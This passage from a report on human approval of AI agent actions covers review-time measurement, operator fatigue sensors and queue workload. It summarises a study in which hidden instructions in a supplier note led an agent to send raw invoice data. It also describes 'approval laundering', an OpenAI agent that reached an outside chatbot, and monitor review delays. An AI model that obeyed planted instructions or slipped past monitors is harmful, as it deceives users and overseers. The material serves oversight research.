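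The boundary between reading and deciding is the least reliable. People start to form a judgement while they read, and a one-line command requires no scrolling that could show when they finished reading. Most employers would do better to record both together as review time and leave separating them to laboratories with eye trackers.

When users approve their own agent's actions, the start of review time is also uncertain, because the prompt may appear in an already open window while the user is away. The software can identify some of these absences by recording whether the window was in front and when the user last touched the keyboard or mouse. The same computer should record both the start and end of review, because a server's clock and a laptop's clock can differ by a second or more, which is a large error for a two-second decision.

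### Why a fast decision can be good or bad

Sleepiness tends to slow responses and cause occasional long lapses, while habituation and practice both make responses faster. Faster decisions are not necessarily worse. The English mammogram readers sped up over a long session without finding measurably fewer cancers. A slow decision is just as ambiguous, because the operator may be checking a script, struggling to understand it or talking to a colleague.

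Psychologists call the usual exchange between haste and errors the speed-accuracy trade-off. A standard account of it, the drift-diffusion model, treats a decision as a noisy build-up of evidence. The person answers when the evidence reaches a limit in one direction or the other, here "safe" or "dangerous". Let v be the average amount of evidence the person gains per second and a the amount they require before answering. If the person starts halfway between the limits and the random noise has a standard deviation of 1 after one second, then

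share of wrong answers = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2av))

average decision time = (a ÷ v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. The values of v and a below are invented.

| Operator | v | a | Average time | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.3 | 4 | 11.1 seconds | 8% |
| Hasty | 0.3 | 2 | 3.6 seconds | 23% |
| Skilled | 0.6 | 2 | 2.8 seconds | 8% |
| Sleepy | 0.15 | 4 | 14.3 seconds | 23% |

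The hasty operator gathers evidence as quickly as the careful one but decides after gathering half as much, and so makes nearly three times as many mistakes. The skilled operator is the fastest and is as accurate as the careful one. The sleepy operator is the slowest and does no better than the hasty one. Ranking these four by speed therefore doesn't show who makes the fewest mistakes.

The model also describes a person who leans towards approval before seeing any evidence. This operator starts close to the "safe" limit, so they approve quickly and refuse slowly. Reporting approval and refusal times separately can reveal a bias that a combined average would hide, although there are few refusals to time if an operator refuses only 3% of prompts. Researchers developed the model for choices that take a second or two, and it assumes that the person is looking at the evidence. It explains why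 speed is not always a guide to accuracy, but it cannot predict how long someone should spend on a 40-line script.

### A 60-word prompt approved in two seconds

Some approvals are too fast for the operator to have read the text at all. Suppose a prompt contains 60 words and the operator reads at 240 words a minute, a reasonable assumption for ordinary prose. Reading it once takes

60 ÷ 240 × 60 = 15 seconds.

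An operator who approves after two seconds has had time to read about eight words. Reading the whole 60-word prompt in that time would require a speed of 1,800 words a minute. Even a very quick reader, at 400 words a minute, would need nine seconds, so the conclusion that the operator didn't finish the prompt doesn't depend much on the exact reading speed.

The operator may still have seen enough to make a decision. If 48 of the 60 words are the same in every prompt, only 12 are new, and reading those takes three seconds. An operator who watched the agent compose the command may also have finished reading it before the prompt opened. The reading-time floor, the shortest time in which somebody could read the text, can identify prompts that the operator did not read in full while they were open, but not which of those the operator needed to read.

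Word counts also work badly for code. A command that deletes a folder can be only three short terms long and still take some thought, because the danger depends on what the folder contains. A trial would give a more realistic minimum time for commands than any reading rate. Experienced reviewers would examine prompts of each type, then answer a question about what the command would do. The minimum would be the fastest time at which they still answered correctly.

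At the other extreme, some agents produce more text than anyone could read. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, describe a mathematics project in which OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. They estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to get through the output. Ordinary office use can also produce more than people have time to read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that even non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

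### Better measures than the average

Suppose one operator spends 20 seconds on each of 100 prompts, while another spends two seconds on 90 of them and 182 seconds on each of the other ten. Both average 20 seconds, but their medians are 20 and two seconds. The most important fact about the second operator is which prompts took 182 seconds, and neither the average nor the median shows that. Spending the extra time on the ten riskiest commands would be sensible selective reading, but long delays on ten harmless ones may mean the operator was dozing or on the phone.

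An employer therefore needs the whole distribution of review times, or at least the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles. As with catch rates, the employer should compare each operator's figures from early in the shift with that same operator's figures from late in the shift.

The share of decisions below the reading-time floor should rise if an operator stops reading. The share of very long decisions, such as those over three times the operator's median for that type of prompt, should rise with sleepiness. Both shares could rise in the same hour, and the average might then hardly change. Long decisions should be checked against what the operator did during them. An operator who opened the script and searched the session record was probably working, but three minutes without any activity could be a lapse, an interruption or slow reading.

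It also helps to check whether review time still depends on the prompt's contents. Suppose an operator initially takes eight seconds over a 20-word prompt and 28 seconds over a 100-word one. The extra 80 words took 20 seconds, a reading speed of 240 words a minute. Later, the same operator takes three seconds over a 20-word prompt and five over a 100-word one. The extra 80 words now take two seconds, or 2,400 words a minute, so the operator has almost certainly stopped reading the longer prompts to the end.

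Approval times for risky and routine prompts should also be compared, using prompts of similar length. An operator who learns to skip boilerplate will spend less time per word but should still slow down for a deletion on a shared server. If the extra time for risky prompts also disappears, skill is a much less likely explanation for the faster approvals. A statistical model can estimate the effects of length and risk together if someone other than the operator has rated the risk of each prompt.

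Mitchell and colleagues propose two "time-based signatures" of failing oversight. Either review time drops while the approval rate stays the same, or review time doesn't increase as the agent's operations become more complex.

Spending no more time on complicated changes than on simple ones is a more useful sign of inattention than reviewing faster at a steady approval rate. A stable approval rate means little when operators approve 97% of prompts, because it can rise by only three percentage points even if they stop reading altogether. Operators who are getting better at the job could also review faster at a steady approval rate. It is harder to think of a good reason for spending no more time on complicated changes, though clear summaries could be one.

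The prompts can change too. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer shows signs of fatigue. If so, review times would fall partly because of the agent, so an employer needs to keep the text of each prompt along with its timestamps. They also recommend recording whether operators ask for more information when the stakes rise, because a reviewer who stops asking questions has probably stopped reviewing.

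Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all such records are a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could reuse them to judge performance. They also point to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people have a reason to aim for it. If an employer penalises approvals below 15 seconds, an operator can open the prompt, wait 16 seconds without reading it, and approve it. This would improve the logged times without raising the catch rate.

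### Whether slower decisions were better in an experiment

A request can look harmless when the danger lies in what the agent did earlier. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the final request reveals the problem.

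Hossain and colleagues tested how to show operators the missing history. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each person judged 12 requests, six of them malicious, in a session of about 20 minutes. The first interface gave only a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of every earlier step. The fourth, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect just above the buttons.

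The times and percentages below come from the study, with approvals converted into catches and false alarms. d′ and c are calculated from the catch and false-alarm rates.

| Interface | Median time | Correct decisions | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 16.3 s | 68.3% | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 23.4 s | 73.3% | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
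| Details and full log | 38.6 s | 77.5% | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 33.2 s | 80.8% | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Over the first three rows, people took longer and decided better, but the improvement shouldn't be credited to the extra time itself, which they spent reading additional information. People who saw only the short description spent a median of 16 seconds on it and still approved 55% of the malicious requests. Those 16 seconds would satisfy most minimum reading times, but the description didn't include where the file came from, so reading it for longer wouldn't have helped them find out.

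The comparison between the log and the ledger is more informative because both contained the same facts. People using the ledger were about 5.4 seconds faster (95% interval 0.1 to 11 seconds). After statistical adjustment, they approved 7.9 percentage points fewer malicious requests, but the interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the ledger may not have improved decisions at all. Still, it seems to have saved time without making decisions much worse, which shows that a faster review is not necessarily a poorer one.

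People also became more willing to refuse as they saw more, as the values of c show. Users of the ledger refused 17 of 120 harmless requests, compared with ten for users of the short description. Part of the higher catch rate therefore came with more false alarms, but the rise in d′ suggests that people also got better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. Violations that depended on a connection across several steps remained hard to see, and users of the log and users of the ledger each approved seven of 30.

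The study doesn't show whether a given person decides better when they take longer, because it compares interfaces and different people used each one. Sorting one person's decisions by speed would not show this either, because difficult requests take longer and also produce more mistakes. Slow decisions could therefore look worse even if the extra time helped. A proper test would give everyone the same requests and randomly vary the minimum time before the approve button becomes active.

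The experiment is also a limited guide to a full shift. Half of the requests were malicious, Hossain and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance, and 20 minutes is too short to cause much fatigue. On a workload scale from 0 to 100, people rated the log at 44 and the ledger at 43, against 27 for the short description. An operator who can spend 33 seconds carefully reviewing each of 12 prompts may not be able to do the same for 300.

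### Approvals that arrive too late

A slow decision can be dangerous even when the operator judged the request correctly. Suppose an agent asks at 9:00 to delete a branch of code. The operator reads the request, checks that nobody has used the branch for a year, and goes into a meeting. At 9:20 a colleague adds new work to the branch, and at 9:40 the operator approves the deletion. The approval is stale because it rests on facts that are no longer true.

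The request may change during the delay. Hossain and colleagues cite research on "approval laundering", in which the action a user approves differs from the one the agent carries out. Their design ties each approval to the exact details the operator reviewed and checks again if those details change. This would stop an agent from swapping one file for another, but it would not save the colleague's work, because the branch name stayed the same. To cover that case, the software would also have to record which version of the branch the operator saw and ask again if a newer one existed just before the command ran.

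Many systems limit the delay with a timeout. If the software approves the action by default when time runs out, every request goes through while the operator is asleep. Refusing by default is usually less dangerous, but stopping halfway through a database change can also do damage. Leaving the agent paused avoids both outcomes, but the task stays unfinished and the request becomes increasingly out of date.

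Timeouts can also distort the error rates. Suppose an operator catches half of the dangerous actions they answer, and 10% of prompts time out. Counting timeouts as the operator's decisions gives a catch rate of 55% if the system automatically refuses those actions and 45% if it approves them. The operator's judgement is the same in both cases, so the log should record timeouts as a separate outcome.

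Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes dividing the time available for a decision by the time a competent person needs to review it, to judge whether approval is feasible. If the result is below one, nobody can give an informed approval, and the organisation must either let the machine act within limits or not automate the action. Ghanem offers no experimental data for the framework, but the principle is hard to dispute.

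The ratio of the time available for a review to the time a proper review takes has to account for queueing. If an action must happen within 60 seconds and a proper review takes 30, the ratio is two with no queue. If the prompt spends 45 of those seconds in a queue, the reviewer has 15 left and the ratio is 0.5. Ghanem suggests monitoring queue depth and median review time, but the median will fall if reviewers start approving prompts unread, and the ratio will appear to improve. The time a competent person needs therefore has to be measured in unhurried reviews.

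For decisions such as isolating a computer that is leaking data, Ghanem argues that organisations would in practice drop a requirement to approve each action. The alternative is that an accountable person authorises a class of reversible actions in advance, such as blocking a network address for a limited time, and people audit a sample afterwards.

### The pressure to remove the gate

Delay gives organisations a reason to remove approvals from ordinary work too. By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck on the agents' output. According to the same Anthropic report, as quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, sessions with the company's model Claude are "around 80% idly waiting for human input".

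TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* describes the 80% figure more precisely as the share of interactive session time that Claude spends waiting for human input. That input could be permission for an action, an answer to a question, or the next instruction after a finished task. A session left open over lunch might also count. The figure therefore doesn't measure approval latency, and it doesn't show whether the operators read what they approved.

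If an agent spends 80% of a session waiting for people, making it work infinitely fast would shorten the session by only a fifth, while removing all the waiting would make the session five times as fast. This is why speeding up people, or doing without them, is so tempting. But if approvals accounted for only 10 of those 80 percentage points, removing them would make the session just 11% faster, and the agent would still spend most of its time waiting for someone to give it work.

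People seem to step in less as agents improve. Anthropic found that its own employees' interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. Better agents need fewer corrections, so the decline alone does not show that oversight got worse. The figure also counts interventions of every kind, and it is not evidence that delays caused the change.

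### When the agent keeps working during the review

An agent paused for approval does no harm while it waits, but an agent monitored after the fact continues to act until somebody stops it. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, propose measuring this delay as time-to-review-and-patch. It adds up the time from the agent's action to an automated monitor's alert, from the alert to a human review, and from the review to a remedy.

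They apply it to an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the agent's run two and a half hours after that, so almost nine-tenths of the total delay came after the review began.

The account does not show why the last stage took so long, because that stage starts when the review begins and combines reading, deciding and carrying out the decision. The reviewer may have needed two hours to understand what the agent had done, or may have understood at once and then waited for someone with the authority to stop the run. More training would help with the first problem, and a stop button on the reviewer's own screen would help with the second. A separate timestamp for the decision to stop would show whether the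 delay came before or after it.

Alerts can also arrive faster than people can review them. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 session records a week, and people review about 50 of these after automated filtering. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags needing human attention, which would take 100 weeks to clear at that rate. They suggest that governments treat a sudden increase in review times as an alarm, because it can mean that an incident has overwhelmed the reviewers. They also warn that long delays may lead companies to let AI agents resolve alerts by themselves, and they want companies to report those cases separately.

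Reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency, as Pistillo and colleagues concede. But if each review normally takes half an hour, clearing the 5,000 flags in one week with the same staff would leave 18 seconds for each. The company could then report a short time-to-review-and-patch even though hardly anyone had read the records. Pistillo and colleagues propose a second measure that would reveal this problem, the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the reviewers.

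## Measuring the operator's own fatigue

A run of long pauses in a review log can come from a sleepy operator or a careful one, and measuring the operator directly might show which. Sleep researchers and aviation psychologists have several instruments for this, but they developed most of them to detect tiredness, so an employer who relies on approvals needs to know whether operators who score badly also miss dangers.

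| Instrument | What it records | Time or equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Psychomotor vigilance test | Reaction times to a simple signal | 10 minutes, or 3 in a short version, away from work |
| Karolinska Sleepiness Scale | One rating of sleepiness from 1 to 9 | A few seconds |
| NASA Task Load Index | Six ratings of how demanding a task was | A short questionnaire after the task |
| Eye tracking | Gaze, blinks and eyelid opening | Cameras near the screen, or special glasses |
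| Wrist sensor | Heart rate, variation between beats, breathing | A watch, worn throughout or for short readings |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electrical activity of the brain | Electrodes on the scalp |

### Reaction tests

In the psychomotor vigilance test, a person watches a screen and presses a key as soon as a signal appears. *Hybrid framework of fatigue* describes a ten-minute version in which the signal is a running millisecond counter and the gaps between signals vary unpredictably from two to ten seconds. A response slower than half a second usually counts as a lapse, and a press before the signal counts as a false start. Counting false starts keeps people from avoiding lapses by pressing the key all the time.

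The signal is unmistakable and the response never changes, so skill makes little difference and a slow press mostly reflects a lapse in attention. This makes the test sensitive to lost sleep, but it doesn't measure the judgement that an approval requires. An operator who no longer reads prompts could still react quickly to the counter and get a perfect score, then approve a deletion without reading it.

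Basner, Mollicone and Dinges (2011), in *Validity and Sensitivity of a Brief Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT-B)*, developed a shorter test because many workplaces consider the ten-minute version impractical. Three-minute versions fit into a shift. In *The Association between Working Hours with Vigilance and Executive Function*, intensive-care nurses took one before work and again after 4, 8 and 12 hours, in a quiet room about 50 metres from the ward. Mollicone, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Use of the psychomotor vigilance test*, had air medical crews test themselves on duty, and treated about 12 lapses and false starts as the limit for passing.

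The closest evidence on missed dangers comes from simulated baggage screening. Basner and Rubinstein (2011), in *Fitness for duty*, studied 36 volunteers, none of them professional screeners, in a laboratory over four days and found that a three-minute test predicted how fatigue would reduce their screening performance. An earlier experiment by Basner, Rubinstein and colleagues (2008), *Effects of Night Work, Sleep Loss and Time on Task*, found that night work and lost sleep made people less accurate at detecting threats. As that study went on, participants responded faster, caught more threats and raised more false alarms, so their speed alone would have been a poor guide to their judgement.

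Results from an ordinary shift are less encouraging. In *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026) gave 38 Moroccan air traffic controllers a three-minute test before and after work. Their average reaction time rose from 379 to 401 milliseconds, a difference that could be due to chance. Among 13 trainees in a simulator, it fell from 531 to 501 milliseconds. Depending on the group, only 33% to 55% of people slowed down as expected.

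Testing someone once before a shift and once after it therefore reveals very little about that person. The test may still work well for its original purpose, because its reputation comes from experiments with severe sleep loss. An ordinary shift may not have tired these controllers much.

### Ratings of sleepiness and workload

The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale is a single question, answered from 1 to 9, about how sleepy a person has felt over the last ten minutes. A score of 1 means extremely alert, 5 means neither alert nor sleepy, 7 means sleepy but with no effort to keep awake, and 9 means fighting sleep. *Self-Reported Sleepiness after 2, 4, and 7 Consecutive Night Shifts* lists all nine labels. In that study, Danish police officers filled in the scale every four hours while awake.

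*Methods for Assessment of Sleep and Circadian Rhythms in Cardiovascular Research* states that a score of 7 or more may indicate impaired performance. The same review describes a study in which 16 women rated themselves eight times a day for three days. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with slower reactions, lapses and signs of sleepiness in the EEG, which means the measures share about a third of their variation. The scale therefore measures sleepiness, but the study did not test whether people with high scores miss more dangers.

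The NASA Task Load Index measures how demanding a task felt. *A nutritional blend of taurine, vitamins B6, B9, and B12*, a clinical trial that used the index, lists six ratings: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration.

A high workload score can accompany better oversight. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the full log of an agent's steps was associated with a higher workload and a higher catch rate. A falling score over a shift could mean that the prompts have become easier or that the operator has stopped reading them. The questionnaire is more useful for comparing two designs of an approval prompt, if the employer also measures the catch rate for each.

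### Brain activity in air traffic controllers

EEG can detect severe sleepiness at work. Åkerstedt (2024), in *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)*, recalls recording train drivers at night. Some fell asleep while driving, and one passed a red signal. Alpha activity, a brain rhythm, was especially strong at these moments. The finding is most relevant to operators who supervise an agent as it runs, because an agent at an approval gate waits for an answer.

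Milder losses of alertness are harder to detect. In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (2020), Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues first gave 13 students two ten-minute reaction tests while recording from 61 electrodes. The students were fastest in the first minute and slowest in the ninth, so the researchers labelled these minutes high and low vigilance and trained a statistical model to tell them apart.

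The researchers then tried the approach on professional air traffic controllers, ten according to the paper's abstract and 14 according to its methods section. The controllers wore 16 electrodes and supervised simulated traffic based on real flights at Munich airport. In a 15-minute calibration run, the researchers labelled the first five minutes as high vigilance and the last five as low. A model trained on each controller's calibration run then classified vigilance in two 45-minute runs with up to 84% accuracy. Using only two electrodes reduced accuracy by 4% to 17%.

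The researchers defined "low vigilance" as late in the run and did not test whether it coincided with missed conflicts between aircraft, so the 84% is not a rate of detecting mistakes. A model could identify late periods from anything that changes with time, such as a controller's posture or drying electrode gel. To keep the controllers alert, the researchers also asked them two questions about the traffic during the first five minutes of calibration, so the model may partly have learned to recognise people who had just answered a question.

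The accuracy figure also comes from the cut-off that worked best on the data, whereas an employer would have to choose a cut-off in advance. Among the students, whose performance the researchers did measure, the correlation between the EEG index and reaction time was only −0.24, meaning the two shared about 6% of their variation.

### Eye movements and the difference between boredom and tiredness

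People who supervise a machine for a long time may give it less attention, which psychologists call disengagement, or they may become less alert in general. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*. Twelve volunteers supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. When the autopilot made a large change to the altitude, speed, heading or flaps, they had to approve it if it went in the same direction as the previous large change and reject it otherwise.

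The wait between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds. The researchers used long waits to produce disengagement and the total time worked to produce lower vigilance. During long waits, people moved their eyes less often and kept them still for longer. Based on the published model, they blinked roughly 60% more in the last tenth of the session than in the first. The opening between their eyelids also narrowed, but only by about 2%, and this result became uncertain once the model allowed for people changing at different rates.

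Long waits made responses slower, but neither long waits nor time worked measurably reduced accuracy, which averaged 90%. Participants' eyes showed signs of lower vigilance without a measurable rise in wrong decisions. However, the researchers excluded changes that received no response, about 10% by their count. In a monitoring task, these are the closest equivalent to missed dangers, so the analysis may have left out the most important failures.

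Eye data also predicted little about individual responses. A statistical model using eye data from the seconds before each change correctly predicted whether the response would be fast or slow 56% of the time at best, compared with 50% for guessing.

Distinguishing the two states could still matter for approvals. A user who waits 20 minutes for an agent's next request seems more likely to disengage, while a reviewer with a constant queue may become less alert. An employer who knew which had happened could decide whether to fill the waits or shorten the session.

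### Heart rate over a shift

Aich and colleagues also took two-minute readings from a watch before and after each shift or simulator session. Over a shift, the controllers' average heart rate fell from 83.8 to 80.9 beats a minute, and the watch's stress score fell from 45 to 39.5. They combined heart rate and stress score with breathing rate, blood oxygen and variation in the time between heartbeats into an index of strain. They expected the index to fall because, in theory, monotonous work reduces both bodily arousal and vigilance. It fell in 68% to 80% of people, depending on the group.

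Some of their own data fit this theory badly. In the simulator, higher strain scores went with slower reactions and more sleepiness. A falling score should then mean faster reactions and less sleepiness, and the trainees did react slightly faster after their sessions. Among the working controllers, the score had no clear relationship with reaction time, and its fall over the shift could be due to chance.

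Heart rate can fall for many reasons unrelated to vigilance. Aich and colleagues mention time of day, posture, getting used to the measurements and the prospect of going home. They did not compare the index with controllers' errors, so their study is not evidence that a watch can predict missed dangers.

### What the sensors showed about missed defects

The October 2026 study of people overseeing a coding agent is a more direct test, because Dissanayake and colleagues planted the defects and knew who missed them. Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing signals. The watch signals did not reliably differ between tasks in which people fixed a silent defect and tasks in which they left it in the code, but arousal declined gradually over the session. The signal from the glasses' pulse sensor was too noisy to use.

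The link between gaze and performance reversed when people were compared with themselves. Overall, people's eyes came to rest about 147 times a minute in tasks where they resolved the defect and 167 times in tasks where they did not. But the 16 people who resolved one silent defect and left the other unresolved had about seven more rests a minute in the task they got right. An alarm based on the overall averages would have tended to flag these people when they were doing well. The researchers averaged the signals over whole tasks, so they may have missed brief changes.

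The computer's ordinary logs of time and typing distinguished tasks where people resolved the defect from the others better than the watch and the glasses did. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. They also went without typing for 62% of the time on the resolved tasks, compared with 43% on the others, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Part of the difference is a result of finding the defect, because repairing it takes time.

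### Whether it is enough to ask the operator

Åkerstedt, who helped to develop the Karolinska scale, argues that people's own ratings are the best indicator of dangerous sleepiness. He links these ratings to the feeling of heavy eyelids. His group defined the top of the scale as a state everyone can recognise, fighting sleep and being unable to stay awake. If people can feel when they are dangerously sleepy, an employer can find out by asking one question and has little reason to use electrodes.

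Åkerstedt's view deserves weight because he has compared ratings with EEG recordings in real workplaces, but he is assessing his own scale. Other sleep researchers have found that sleepy people cannot reliably judge how impaired they are.

A bigger difficulty is that people who are wide awake also miss dangers, often while feeling confident, as in the coding-agent study. Before that experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users about times when they had accepted its output without checking. Three described lapses that a question about sleepiness would not have detected: one knew it was happening and called it a problem of discipline, another said they might not notice when very busy, and a third realised only after the AI had cited an article that didn't exist.

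Asking how carefully people checked may work better. The 16 people who resolved one defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, in the task they got right. But they gave the higher rating after finding and fixing a defect, which would make most people feel thorough. Goodhart's law applies here too, since an operator who expects a reprimand for a rating of 2 will report a 4.

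Self-report may therefore be enough to decide when somebody needs a rest, but it cannot establish that the approval gate is working.

### Interruptions, false alerts and the use of health data

Four three-minute reaction tests take 12 minutes of an eight-hour shift, or 2.5%, plus any time walking to a quiet room. Four ten-minute tests would take 40 minutes, and prompts would pile up in the meantime. The test also gives the operator a change of task, which may restore some of the attention it is supposed to measure.

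Continuous sensors avoid the interruption but can produce many false alerts. Suppose a system checks an operator every five minutes and is right 84% of the time, whether or not the operator is drowsy. An eight-hour shift has 96 checks. If the operator is drowsy at a tenth of them, the system will raise about eight correct alerts and about 14 false ones. Nearly two-thirds of the alerts would be false, so a manager who sent the operator home after the first one would usually be wrong.

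The data can also reveal more than fatigue. Heart readings may point to an illness that an employee has not disclosed, and questions about sleep concern life outside work. When Aich and colleagues added sleep, caffeine and age to their index, age received 53% of the weight in the trainee group. They then moved these three factors into a separate score, which they suggest could show before a shift whether someone is fit for duty, but an employer who used it would be judging staff partly by age.

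Aich and colleagues warn that employers could use monitoring to punish staff, and they call for research on consent and control of the data. But they propose that investigators use the strain score after an incident as evidence of the controller's state, and staff may find it hard to distinguish this from punishment. If an operator approves a disastrous command in the tenth hour of work, a high score would not show that strain caused the error. It could still help to blame the operator for a shift length that the employer chose.

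Employees who fear this have good reason to hide their fatigue, which would make both the measurements and the working conditions worse. An employer could reduce the risk by showing individual results only to the operator, giving managers group averages, and making a paid break the only consequence of a bad result. Participation should also be voluntary, though it is hard to refuse an employer's request freely.

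### What is practical in an office

The sleepiness scale is the easiest instrument to use in an office, because operators can answer it between prompts. A three-minute reaction test is also practical a few times a shift, particularly at night, when lost sleep is a greater concern. The employer should average the test results over many operators or days instead of judging one person by one score. The workload questionnaire is useful when the employer changes the prompts or the staffing, but repeating it every hour adds little.

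Eye trackers, EEG and heart sensors belong in studies with volunteers, where researchers can compare the readings with seeded tests. The equipment is difficult to use daily. Dissanayake and colleagues could accept only people who could work without their prescription glasses, and Sebastiani and colleagues asked the controllers to limit all movement, especially of the head.

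## Workload and the reliability of approval as a safeguard

An employer sets its operators' workload by deciding how many agents they cover and which actions need approval, whereas it can only measure how tired they are. Workload affects how long each approval prompt waits, how much time the operator can spend on it, and how many harmless prompts come before the next dangerous one.

### What makes up the workload

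*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) defines reviewers' load as the number of items they receive multiplied by the time each item needs for a proper review. If the load exceeds the time reviewers have, some items go unreviewed or each gets less attention. Naito calls this an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, but for a single operator it is simple arithmetic. Someone who needs 40 seconds to review a prompt properly can review at most 90 prompts an hour.

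An operator who covers more agents receives more approval prompts. If each review takes 40 seconds, the operator can complete at most 90 an hour, so nine agents that each request approval ten times an hour take up the whole hour. Switching between agents also lengthens reviews, because an operator who moves from one user's database to another user's tax spreadsheet first has to work out what the second agent is doing. If that adds 15 seconds to each review, the hourly maximum falls to 65. Sending all of an agent's prompts to the same reviewer would avoid some switches, but a reviewer who sees one reliable agent all day may come to overtrust it.

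Hiring more reviewers only delays overload if the number of prompts keeps growing. Naito calculates that when load grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth in prompts gains more time than a single round of hiring. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), lists human oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways such systems can fail.

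### A queue with one reviewer

A reviewer falls behind well before the load reaches the maximum, because prompts don't arrive at even intervals. Suppose prompts reach a single reviewer at random, and reviews take 40 seconds on average, with many shorter ones and a few much longer. Utilisation is the share of the reviewer's available time that reviews take up:

utilisation = prompts per hour × 40 ÷ 3,600

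The standard queueing formula for this case gives the average time a prompt waits before the reviewer opens it:

mean wait = 40 seconds × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

| Prompts per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 67% | 80 seconds | 1.3 |
| 80 | 89% | 320 seconds | 7 |
| 88 | 98% | 29 minutes | 43 |

Increasing the rate from 60 to 80 prompts an hour adds a third to the work and quadruples the wait. Increasing it from 80 to 88 makes the wait more than five times as long. Even at 88 prompts an hour, the reviewer has enough time for every review, so Naito's condition still holds. But a random burst of prompts creates a backlog, and the reviewer can clear it only in spare time, which falls from 20 minutes an hour at 60 prompts to 80 seconds at 88.

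The same formula explains why reviewers hurry. If the reviewer with 88 prompts an hour cuts the average review from 40 seconds to 30, utilisation drops to 73% and the mean wait falls from 29 minutes to about 80 seconds. The reviewer sees the benefit the same day, and users stop complaining about stalled agents. Any extra misses may go unnoticed for months, so even a conscientious reviewer could easily conclude that the shorter reviews were an improvement.

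The 29-minute wait is a long-run average that a queue this busy would reach only after days of continuous work. If a reviewer starts with an empty queue, the wait would be roughly six minutes after one hour of work and 15 minutes after eight hours. The pressure to hurry is therefore greatest at the end of the shift, when the reviewer has also been working longest. If the catch rate falls in the last hour, the cause could be the backlog, the hours worked or both, so an employer needs to record the queue length along with the time.

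Reading selectively can lengthen the queue, even though it is a sensible use of limited attention. Suppose the reviewer spends 10 seconds on 90% of prompts and 310 seconds on the rest. The average is still 40 seconds, but at 80 prompts an hour the mean wait rises from 320 seconds to about 16 minutes, because quick decisions wait behind long ones. A separate queue for risky actions would prevent this without rushing the reviewer.

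When users approve their own agents' actions, the number of agents normally limits the queue. Each agent stops at an approval gate and sends no further requests, so a user with five agents normally has at most five prompts waiting. An overloaded user has idle agents rather than a growing queue. The user is still under pressure to hurry, perhaps more so, because they want the finished work.

### Too few prompts

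Underload is a separate danger. At five prompts an hour, reviews take up less than 6% of the reviewer's time. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, the reviewer will see one about once every 25 eight-hour shifts. The reviewer may get distracted between prompts, forget what the agent was doing, and get little practice in judging commands.

An approval gate limits the harm from an inattentive reviewer, because the agent does nothing until it gets an answer. Without a gate, an agent can keep acting after its supervisor has stopped paying attention. In the simulated autopilot study by Ficarella and colleagues, long waits slowed people's responses without measurably reducing the accuracy of the responses they gave. A more likely problem at a gate is that a manager notices an idle reviewer and assigns other work, which gives the reviewer a reason to clear each prompt quickly, much like a user in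 the middle of a project.

Adding harmless prompts to keep a reviewer busy would be a mistake because it speeds up habituation. Seeded tests, or practice at the work the agents do, would be a better use of the time. The vigilance experiment that found no decline at a medium load suggests that a medium load may also work well for approvals, but nobody has established what that load is.

### What workers say about overseeing AI

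Workers who supervise AI closely report more strain. Boston Consulting Group's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* presents the management consultancy's survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity.

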